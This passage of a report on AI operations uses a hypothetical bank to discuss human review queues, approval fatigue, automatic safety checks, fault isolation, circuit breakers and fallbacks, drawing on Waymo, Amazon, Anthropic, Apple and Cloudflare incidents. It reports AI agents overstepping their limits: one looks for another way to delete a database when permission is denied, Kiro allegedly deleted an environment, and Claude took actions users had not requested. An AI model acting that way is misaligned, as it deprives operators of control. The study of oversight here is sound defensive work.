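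The bank can at least notice the fault early. Normally, about 25 replies enter the queue every 15 minutes, and that number rarely varies by more than ten by chance. During the fault, 50 enter. An alarm on this count would go off within 15 minutes, when the backlog is about 20. If the team then removes the faulty version's replies from the queue and handles them with its fallback, the reviewers catch up in an hour.

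The bank can also move more people onto review. If reviewers spend half of each day answering rejected cases by hand to limit fatigue, then while eight are reviewing, another eight who know the work can join them. Together, the sixteen can review 240 replies an hour, enough to absorb the doubling, though the rejected cases will have to wait.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had this kind of overload on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and then wait for an answer.

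Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that traffic signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests from the cars rose well above their usual number. Remote staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

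Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to continue without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to fetch it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars.

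The overload spread to the phone line for emergency services. The city's emergency department called the line 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. The bank should keep a separate line for staff to report faults, so that the backlog from a fault doesn't delay the report.

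Most of the cars seem to have been able to cope without help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the company introduced the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment. A rule that causes few problems with a small fleet can become a hazard with a large one. The default of waiting for a reply also made matters worse, because a car waiting at a junction blocks the road, whereas an unanswered refund request can sit harmlessly in a database.

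Waymo's staffing depends on few cars needing help at the same moment. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio isn't enough to judge how busy the workers are, because their load also depends on how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven driverless-vehicle companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote staff intervene.

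Most of Waymo's changes reduce or sort the requests. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they ask less often. Waymo also told the city that it had created a system for prioritizing problems, but declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted a workforce that could grow quickly in an emergency. Extra staff would help, but the alert and the blackout marking deal with the cause of the surge and don't require Waymo to find dozens of trained people on a Saturday evening. Waymo gives no figure for how many requests these two measures prevent.

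### Amazon's argument against approval

Some engineers want to go further and stop relying on human approval. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, made this case in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He says people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them with a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day in an emergency room and, after weeks of false alarms, eventually misses a real one.

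Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. Whoever deployed the agent is responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved the particular step. Amazon combines this with layers of permissions: fixed rules that forbid destructive actions, a maximum set of rights for each agent, and narrower rights for each task.

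The permissions address a problem that Brandwine describes with agents. An agent that has to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it, and if it is told only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Brandwine reports much better results when the agent is told that the deletion would disrupt a live service, but gives no figures.

An incident at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 supports the case for tight permissions. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, allegedly deleted and recreated an environment, causing an interruption of about 13 hours to a service that lets customers track their cloud costs. Amazon blames a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and denies that AI was the cause. On either account, an agent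 without the right to delete the environment could not have done this. Yet Amazon evidently did not think permissions were enough, since its new safeguards also included mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report on an internal email by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology. According to the report, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* presents the extra reviews as fact and describes them as a return of humans to the loop.

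Amazon denies reports that engineers working with AI tools face new approval requirements. It adds that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, which is the same kind of fault as the bank's old fee table.

Other internal documents describe a broader rule. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change and record it in an approval tool. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Amazon's denial and this report can both be true if the rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not engineers had used AI.

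A second reviewer might not have prevented the outages. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date, but a colleague who consulted the same page would probably have agreed with the advice. The costliest outage, on 5 March, lost 6.3 million orders, according to the documents that NDTV describes. It followed a change that someone deployed without going through the formal approval process. That is a good reason to make the process impossible to skip, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would have spotted the fault.

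Review also requires enough reviewers. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, notes that Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026 while pushing its engineers to use AI tools. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that mandatory peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. If AI doubles the number of code changes and the number of senior engineers stays the same, either changes wait longer or each one gets less attention.

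Quinn's criticism also bears on Brandwine's accountability. Quinn accuses Amazon of cutting staff, requiring employees to use AI and then blaming them for not supervising it properly. Holding people responsible can make them more careful about what they deploy, but only if they have the time and authority to control the risk. A customer who has already relied on a wrong fee gains little from a log that names the responsible employee.

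The reset was temporary and covered only critical systems, and Treadwell planned to invest in more durable safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others on AI agents. Brandwine's example of the nurse also suggests reducing approvals rather than abolishing them. False alarms made the nurse careless, so the hospital should have fewer of them, but it still needs someone to answer the real ones.

### What approval rates show

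The usual evidence that reviewers are inattentive is how rarely they refuse a request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, gives an earlier figure of 93%.

A high approval rate by itself proves little, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them. At the bank, a perfect reviewer would approve 86% of the flagged replies. A reviewer who catches only 60% of the errors and wrongly stops 5% of the good replies would approve 87%, so a manager who looked only at approvals could not tell the two apart.

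Anthropic also measured attention in a coding study, for which it hired 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check, in which a second AI model judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

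The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This supports Brandwine's claim that people get worse, but even fresh testers missed about five in six, so shorter sessions would solve only a small part of the problem. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own systems may do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

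Adding the testers to the automatic check would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. Suppose that answering a request takes ten seconds at $45 an hour, and that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Asking a person as well then costs 12.5 cents per command, which is worth the money only if a dangerous command does more than about $22,000 of damage. Some dangerous commands do more damage than that, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

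Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The automatic check also makes mistakes. Anthropic reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a set of changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

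Too many requests also lead people to turn the control off altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of these users surely had a different preference rather than caught an error, but the rejections show that people engage more with a question about the whole task than with one more command in a long series.

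### Replacing approval

Claude Code's design suggests a division of labour in which the user reviews only a small number of unusual cases. Claude can read files without asking, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can easily undo the changes. An automatic check judges riskier actions. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

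The bank can't simply copy this, because dangerous commands are often easy to recognize, whereas a reply with the old overdraft fee looks just like a correct one. Permissions can prevent the assistant from closing an account, but not from giving a wrong answer to a question it is allowed to answer.

**Automatic checks** can replace approval where a program can look up the right answer, such as the current fee in the accounting system. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 held replies are in the queue only because they quote a fee. If the program checks those, 70 replies an hour remain for review. If a fault then doubled that number to 140, the backlog would grow by 20 an hour instead of 80, so removing 30% of the normal queue would cut the backlog's growth by three quarters. The program also needs to be tested with planted errors, since it may fail as quietly as the component it checks.

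**Sampling** can replace approval where the bank can afford a number of errors before it notices a fault. That number is easy to estimate. If reviewers read a share s of the replies and detect a share d of the errors, the average number of wrong replies up to and including the first one they catch is

1 / (s·d)

The bank samples one in 30 unflagged replies. With a detection rate of 60%, a new fault produces an average of 50 wrong replies before a reviewer catches one, however long that takes. The average rises to 97 if detection drops to 31%, as it might when errors are rare. Fifty wrong answers about branch opening hours cost $100, at an assumed $2 each. If each error costs the usual $200, the total is $10,000, and the bank would do better to hold replies of that kind or sample far more of them. The true cost is somewhat higher, because replies keep going out before the reviewer reads the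 sample, and a single error may not reveal a common cause.

**Limits on damage** work best for payments. Suppose 240 of the bank's 300 daily refunds are for $35 or less, and having people approve them costs $720 a day. If 2% are wrong, the bank loses at most $168 a day on them, and reviewers would prevent about $100 of that loss. The bank should pay these refunds without approval and limit the hourly total, which is normally no more than $840. With a limit of $2,000, a fault that granted $35 to every customer who wrote in would reach the limit in under four minutes. The tool should then stop until a person restarts it. The bank also needs a limit per customer, or people will learn to ask for $35 every week.

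| Output | Main control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reply that quotes a fee | Automatic comparison with the accounting system | A program can look up the right answer |
| Branch opening hours | Sampling | The bank can afford 50 errors |
| Refund of $35 or less | Limits per hour and per customer | Approval costs more than it saves |
| Larger refund | Approval | One error can lose $2,000 for good |
| Refusal of a refund | Approval | No payment takes place for a limit to stop |
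| Reply to a customer who can't repay a loan | Approval | The right answer depends on the customer's situation |

With the time it saves, the bank could employ fewer reviewers or let them read more carefully. If the queue shrinks to 400 replies a day, the same eight people can spend ten minutes on each instead of four without working longer. Slower reading may also lead to more false stops, as it did in the emissions experiment, so the bank should use planted errors and replies known to be good to test whether the extra six minutes are worth paying for.

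## Finding and isolating the faulty component

Each reply the bank rejects can also help it find the component that caused the error. This matters most for silent degradation. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examined 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, and 51% of them involved silent degradation. Teams took an average of 4.2 days to notice a silent fault, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. If the bank's system used the old fee table for 4.2 days, it would produce 420 wrong drafts.

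Of the 150 reports, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from a small number of companies. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented cause, which leaves out silent faults that nobody noticed or traced. The true share of silent faults is therefore probably higher.

### Recording what produced each reply

The bank should store the exact versions of the classifier, retriever and rule checker, along with the documents, prompt and model version behind each draft. It should also record which server handled the message, because a model can work on one server and fail on another. Versions shouldn't be recorded as "latest", because the version that label refers to changes over time. Podala Narasimha recommends a single trace that links each request to the model calls, tool calls and approvals that followed from it.

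Keeping these records can conflict with customers' privacy. Microsoft points out that AI systems often keep few logs, delete them early and remove names, which leaves investigators with less evidence. It advises companies to settle this conflict before an incident. The bank could delete the text of replies after a month but keep the version numbers, which reveal very little about a customer, for a year.

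### What the rejected replies have in common

Suppose the bank tries a new prompt on a tenth of its messages. After a day, it compares the held replies that reviewers have read (all figures are assumed):

| Prompt | Held replies read | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Old | 900 | 90 | 10% |

Most of the rejected replies came from the old prompt, but only because the assistant used it for most messages. The new prompt had a higher rejection rate, which suggests that it is the faulty component.

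After one hour, the evidence would be much weaker. If reviewers had rejected 12 replies, four of them from the new prompt, that would exceed the expected one or two, but luck alone produces four or more about 3% of the time. A team that compares twenty versions and documents this way has roughly a 40% chance of finding at least one that looks this bad by luck. An early pattern is a good reason to look closer, and perhaps to hold more replies of that kind.

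Even a large difference doesn't prove that the prompt is at fault. If the bank tried it only on complaints, which are hard to answer well, reviewers would reject more of those replies anyway. The bank should choose the messages for a trial at random, or at least compare replies on the same subject.

### Replaying with one component changed

The team can test its suspicion by running the same messages again with one component changed. It must replace the refund tool with a dummy, or the test will pay out real money. Suppose 30 of the 35 rejected replies were really wrong, and the team replays those 30 messages four times:

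| What the team changes | Replies that are wrong again (assumed) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Drafting model, to the previous version | 19 |
| Document index, to last week's version | 21 |
| Prompt, to the old version | 3 |

Ten errors disappear even when nothing changes, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Without that first run, the team might have seen errors fall from 30 to 19 with the previous model and blamed the newer one. Somebody also has to read the 120 new replies, which takes four reviewers two hours at four minutes per reply.

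This method fails if two components contain the same error. If both the prompt and the index give the old overdraft fee, correcting only one may not change the output. The team can instead start from a complete set of older versions that worked together and add the recent changes one by one.

Sometimes there is no single defect to find. Microsoft notes that bad outputs can arise from a combination of training data, retrieved documents and what the user wrote, and that an investigation may only narrow down the contributing factors.

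### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
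| A wrong setting on one type of chip | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| A change to how Claude picks the next word, which exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Rollbacks from 4 September |

The first fault was hard to see because it affected so few replies. If a bad server handled 0.8% of the bank's replies, or 80 a day, a random sample of one reply in 30 would include fewer than three of them a day. If half of the 80 were wrong, reading 20 replies from each group of servers would be far more informative, because reviewers who catch 60% of errors would find about six in the bad group and probably none in the others.

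The faults also looked like one vague problem. Sonnet 4 had the first two at the same time and possibly the third, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Some users were affected much more than others, because after one request went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, while others saw nothing wrong.

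Complaints rose sharply on 29 August. That day, Anthropic had made a routine change to how it spread requests among servers, which sent more requests to the wrong ones. It didn't immediately connect the change to the complaints. Even if it had, undoing the change would only have reduced the problem, because the routing fault was already more than three weeks old. The most recent change may only have spread an older fault, even when it coincides with a rise in complaints.

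Anthropic's tests didn't show the decline that users reported, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The bank is better placed because its reviewers can read the wrong replies and say what is wrong with each.

The compiler bug had been there for months, hidden by a workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem. Anthropic removed the workaround in August, thinking it had fixed the cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing complaints that fitted the same bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too,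 as a precaution. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records it as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026, that each affected different users. One was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug made it keep deleting the reasoning at every turn after that, so Claude seemed forgetful. Staff had trouble reproducing the bug because of two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed it in most of their sessions. A replay is therefore reliable only if it uses exactly the configuration that customers had. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

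A faulty component can be as small as a single line of a prompt. The change of 16 April was a line that asked for shorter answers, and it had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the harm by removing lines from the prompt and using a broader set of tests to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic immediately restored the old prompt.

### Isolating on suspicion

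A company can act before it has proof, which may take weeks to obtain. Microsoft's rule is to put containing the harm first while investigating at the same time. Its *Incident response readiness for AI systems* asks that a team be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even without knowing the cause. Broader measures follow over the next 24 hours, and fixing the source may take weeks. OpenAI followed roughly this order with GPT-4o, changing the prompt first and then restoring the earlier model.

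How strong does the suspicion have to be? Let q be the chance that the suspect is really at fault, H the hourly loss if it is, and K the hourly cost of isolating it. Isolating it immediately is worthwhile if

q·H > K

Suppose the bank suspects its fee table. If the table is faulty, ten wrong replies an hour reach customers, costing $200 each, so H is $2,000. Staff would have to take over the 60 replies an hour in which the assistant quotes the table. At an assumed six minutes each, K is $270. The bank should therefore hand the topic to staff once it thinks the chance of a fault is above 13.5%, provided it has enough people to answer.

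If the 60 replies were about branch opening hours and an error cost only $2, H would be $20. Isolating the topic would cost more than the errors even if the bank were certain of the fault, so the bank should correct the document without isolating the topic.

The team should save a copy of the suspect version before correcting or removing anything, or it won't be able to replay the fault later. If the harm is serious, the team may isolate several suspect components at once. That stops the errors sooner but doesn't reveal which component caused them, so the team still needs to replay the fault.

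### What each kind of isolation needs

Every way of isolating a component depends on something that the company has to build beforehand.

| What the bank turns off | What it needs in advance | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| A feature, such as tips about savings accounts | A separate switch for it | All other replies |
| A topic, such as fees | A reliable way to recognise the topic | Replies on other topics |
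| Service to a customer group, such as those who write in Swahili | A record of who belongs to the group | Service to everyone else |
| A tool's permissions | A separate login for each tool | All work that doesn't need the tool |
| The current version of a model, prompt or index | An earlier version that still fits the other components | The whole service, without the latest changes |
| Calls to a failing component, by circuit breaker | A failure limit, and something to do instead | Work that doesn't depend on the component |
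| One component's use of shared capacity | A separate pool of capacity for it | Other components, at normal speed |

It is hard to identify every question that falls under a topic. In January 2026, after a Guardian investigation, Google removed its AI-written search summaries for certain questions about liver tests because they gave normal ranges without considering age, sex or ethnicity. Google turned them off only for specific phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reports that slightly reworded questions could still produce a summary.

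The bank would make the same mistake if it blocked messages containing the word "overdraft", because a customer may instead ask what it costs to go below zero. It could block every draft for which the retriever supplied the fee table, however the customer phrased the question. This would also catch questions that the classifier put under the wrong subject.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple suspended a faulty AI feature for one category of apps across a very large service. The feature condensed several phone notifications into one, including news alerts. In December 2024, a summary of a BBC alert falsely told readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster complained that month but got no response until January, when Apple promised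 to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics thought this was inadequate, and more errors followed. Apple then suspended summaries for apps in its "News & Entertainment" category. It kept them for other apps but began showing them in italics.

The suspension protected readers of news without taking the feature away from everyone. It did not fix the cause, and the feature could presumably still get messages from other apps wrong. A wrong summary of a friend's message does less damage than a false report of a suicide attempt under the BBC's logo, so it was reasonable to suspend only news summaries. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep them off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, a standard no summarising model could meet.

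Apple's switch was coarse and slow. 9to5Mac's *This small iOS 18.3 feature removal is a mystery to me* objects that entertainment apps lost their summaries too, although only news had caused trouble. Willison (2024) wrote about the false alert on 14 December and added on 16 January that Apple planned to disable news summaries. The change came in a software update that ordinary users got only on 27 January (MacRumors, 2025), more than six weeks after the false alert and eleven days after the decision became public.

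Willison understood that a small model on the phones generated the summaries. If so, no reviewer at Apple could have stopped a false one before it appeared. A company that runs a model on its customers' devices therefore has an even greater need for a switch it can operate remotely. Apple brought news summaries back in a test version in July 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could now choose them separately for each category.

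A switch for a single feature can work faster. *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta turned off a feature of its image generator, Muse Image, less than a week after launch. The feature let the generator use photos from public Instagram accounts as references. People objected to the loss of privacy rather than to wrong outputs, so Meta didn't have to trace a fault.

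### Permissions and rollbacks

The bank can turn off the refund tool alone by withdrawing its access to the payment system. This works only if the tool has its own login. If it shares one with the tool that changes customers' addresses, both stop. Podala Narasimha's design gives every agent and every class of tool server a separate identity, with credentials that expire quickly. The gateway can also refuse a tool's next request without waiting for those credentials to expire.

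If the assistant gets no signal that the refund tool is off, it may keep drafting replies that tell customers their money is on its way. The bank's gateway should hold any reply that announces a refund until the payment has gone through.

A rollback keeps the whole service running, but the older version has to work with the components around it. Paul and Nandy describe a company whose scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a retriever can find similar ones. The system still used the old model for users' questions, so questions and documents no longer matched. The retriever still returned its usual number of documents, most of them irrelevant, and the system wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

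Restoring the old index would have ended the mismatch. But if an engineer had also switched the questions to the new model, restoring only the index would have brought the mismatch back. The bank should therefore store versions that belong together as a set, including a prompt and the model its engineers adjusted it for.

A rollback also undoes good changes. Returning to last month's index because of one bad document would restore the old versions of all documents updated since then, so replacing only the bad document is better if the team knows which one it is.

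### When a circuit breaker makes things worse

Once a component's failures reach the limit, its circuit breaker returns an error or a prepared response to further calls. After a pause, it lets a few calls through as a test and resumes normal service if they succeed. Fowler adds in *Circuit Breaker* that some errors should not count towards the limit because they are a normal part of the work.

In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022) argues that circuit breakers can turn a partial failure into a complete one. His example is a database split by name across three machines, for A–H, I–R and S–Z, where a surge of requests for people named Aaron overloads the first machine. If the breaker trips for the whole database, people with names in I–Z lose a service that was still working for them, but if it doesn't trip, it helps nobody.

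The bank would face this choice. Suppose the retriever can no longer open the fee documents but finds everything else. Paul and Nandy's breaker trips after five failures in 30 seconds. The bank's retriever handles only about eight calls in that time, and a fee lookup fails once a minute, so the breaker would never trip. If the bank instead set the breaker to trip when 5% of calls fail, it would trip, because 6% are failing, but 940 other replies an hour would lose their source texts.

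A separate breaker for each topic solves this, because the one for fees can trip by itself. A component can also report which of its parts is faulty, so that callers block only that part. This is more complicated to build, and callers must know something about the component's internals.

*Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022) discusses a compromise proposed by some of Brooker's readers, in which the breaker blocks only retries and lets every first attempt through. This can relieve an overloaded database, since retries add to the load. It wouldn't protect the bank's customers from wrong replies, because a wrong reply harms them on the first attempt.

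A breaker needs a measure other than technical errors to catch wrong replies. Paul and Nandy recommend quality scores, such as how relevant the retrieved documents are. The bank could also count rejections by its reviewers, who normally reject about 13% of held replies. If they reject ten of the last twenty from one prompt version, the software could stop using that version. A sound version would reach ten by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 groups of twenty. A milder fault, such as the new prompt's 35% rejection rate, would usually not trigger this breaker, and the team would have to find it by comparing a whole day's rejections.

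### Separate pools

A slow component can stop a service as effectively as a broken one. Paul and Nandy found that in eight of ten incidents involving slow tool responses, a single tool cut the whole system's output by 60–80% within minutes, because the system kept waiting for it and had no capacity left for other requests.

Little's law shows how this would happen at the bank. If the assistant can work on ten messages at once and each takes 20 seconds, then at 1,000 messages an hour it is working on between five and six at any time. If the payment system hangs and each of the 30 refunds an hour waits 15 minutes for an answer, refunds alone would occupy seven or eight of the ten places. The other messages need more than five, so the queue keeps growing, even though only 3% of messages involve a refund. Limiting refunds to three places would leave seven, which is enough for the other messages.

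Paul and Nandy measured the benefit of such separation on a test system with six components: a router for incoming questions, a retriever, a program that ranks what the retriever finds, a language model, a tool runner and a coordinator. They introduced 23 kinds of fault, one at a time, and ran 100 trials of each with and without each protection. Giving every component its own memory, connections and share of the permitted calls reduced the proportion of requests affected by a fault from 78% to 28%, but increased peak memory use by 18%. With circuit breakers, a fault reached an average of 0.4 components, down from 3.8 without them.

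They also tested quality gates, which are automatic checks between components. One gate checks whether the retrieved documents are relevant enough to the question, and another checks whether the answer agrees with those documents. The gates caught 73% of silent faults before they reached users and typically added 0.12 seconds per request. They would probably have caught the mismatched index, but they would have missed the bank's old fee table, as would a second model reading the same index.

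These results come from a single system under laboratory conditions. Each injected fault represented a type that Paul and Nandy had already identified, so the test didn't include any that the protections' designers hadn't anticipated. No person reviewed outputs in the test, so it doesn't show how many of the same faults reviewers would have stopped, or how many of the 27% that the gates missed they would have caught.

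The recovery-time figures are the weakest. Systems with at least three of the protections recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only unstructured monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this baseline is naive, because production teams often have at least automatic retries. The test is also very unlikely to have reproduced the silent faults that took real teams 4.2 days just to notice, since even the baseline systems recovered in about half an hour.

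### Cloudflare's kill switch

A control for isolating a component can itself contain a fault. Cloudflare handles web traffic for many sites and filters out attacks. On 5 December 2025, part of its network failed for 25 minutes after engineers used a kill switch (Cloudflare, 2025).

To protect customers against a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare needed its filter to read larger requests. Engineers introduced that change gradually and noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool then and it had no effect on customers, so they decided to turn off the rule that ran it.

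They used a kill switch meant for misbehaving rules and followed the standard procedure, which had worked several times before. But this was an "execute" rule, which runs a further set of rules, and nobody had used the switch on that type before. The software correctly skipped the rule. A later step then tried to read the results of the further rules, which didn't exist, and crashed. The bug had gone unnoticed for years.

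| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers turn off the rule |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the entire network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts go off |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic flows normally again |

The fault affected customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software who used its standard set of rules. They accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, and nearly every request to their sites returned an error. The newer version, written in a stricter programming language, didn't have the bug.

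Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the outage as Cloudflare being "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". The kill switch was dangerous partly because it reached every server within seconds, whereas Cloudflare rolled out the larger request size in stages. A kill switch has to be fast when something is doing harm, but the testing tool was harming nobody. If Cloudflare had first turned off the rule on 1% of its servers and waited ten minutes, it would probably have seen the errors there and spared almost everyone else.

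Cloudflare had already learned this from a longer outage on 18 November, which also began with a change that went to the whole network at once. It was working on gradual release for such changes but had not finished. It also plans to make its software fall back on a known good state, or let traffic through unscored, when a configuration file is faulty. Letting traffic through may suit a website that would otherwise be unreachable, but the bank's refund tool must not pay when the check on it has failed.

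The same kind of bug could easily occur at the bank. Suppose the team turns off the message classifier because it mislabels complaints. The retriever needs a subject label with every message, and without one it may crash or search the wrong part of the index. For each component it may want to turn off, the bank has to decide what the next component receives instead. Here the classifier's switch could attach the label "unknown", and the retriever could pass any message with that label straight to a member of staff.

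## Keeping the service running, restarting and correcting past errors

The simplest fallback is to hand messages to staff, but this works only while staff can keep up. Some fallbacks are worse than the faulty component they replace, so a company should compare the two before it turns the component off.

### Switching off a faulty fraud model

Indusface's example was a bank that loses a defence when it turns off an unreliable fraud model. Suppose fraudsters would take $50,000 a day from such a bank, in 50 thefts of $1,000, if it screened no payments. The faulty model still stops 60% of these thefts, but it also blocks 1,000 legitimate payments a day, at a cost of $20 each. All the figures in the table are assumptions or are calculated from them.

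| Screening | Fraud prevented per day | Cost of wrongly blocked payments | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fixed rules | $20,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Earlier model | $35,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |

Here the faulty model is better than no screening, and the bank should turn it off only because it has a better alternative. Having no screening would probably cost more than the table shows, because fraudsters would notice and try more often. Fixed rules also become less effective as fraudsters adapt. For example, if the rules hold every payment above $500, fraudsters will learn to send $499.

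The bank could also let the model keep flagging payments but stop it from blocking them. Seven people would then decide whether to block each of the roughly 1,030 payments flagged a day, spending about four minutes per payment. If they catch 60% of the frauds and wrongly stop 5% of the good payments, the net benefit is about $14,000 a day. That is slightly worse than fixed rules, but the bank can start the same afternoon if it has seven people to spare.

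### What can take over the work

For the reply assistant, the closest substitute is an earlier version of the drafting model, if it still exists. A bank that rents its model can't keep an old version after the supplier retires it, which happens about once a year, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026). In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how open-source projects moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Only 40% of the late changes were repairs to a live system, so many of the projects may not have been in active use. Still, popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. A fallback model is especially easy to forget because nobody uses it on a normal day.

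Software can also hide that its model is gone. In 8% of the genuine migrations that Kim's coders checked, the program had turned the error into something that looked like an answer or an empty result. One application for identifying breeds always answered "Golden Retriever". The bank should record the shutdown date of its fallback model, send it a test message every day and raise an alarm whenever it takes over. It also has to keep the old prompt. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that its team's prompts grew from a few lines to a page when they moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1.

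A model from another supplier helps when the first supplier has an outage. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change caused errors in Google's Gemini models for about two hours. According to Google Cloud (2026), the fault also affected Google's own AI support agent and Agent Assist, a product that helps human support staff. A company whose fallback was to have staff answer customers using Agent Assist would have lost part of that fallback at the same time as its model.

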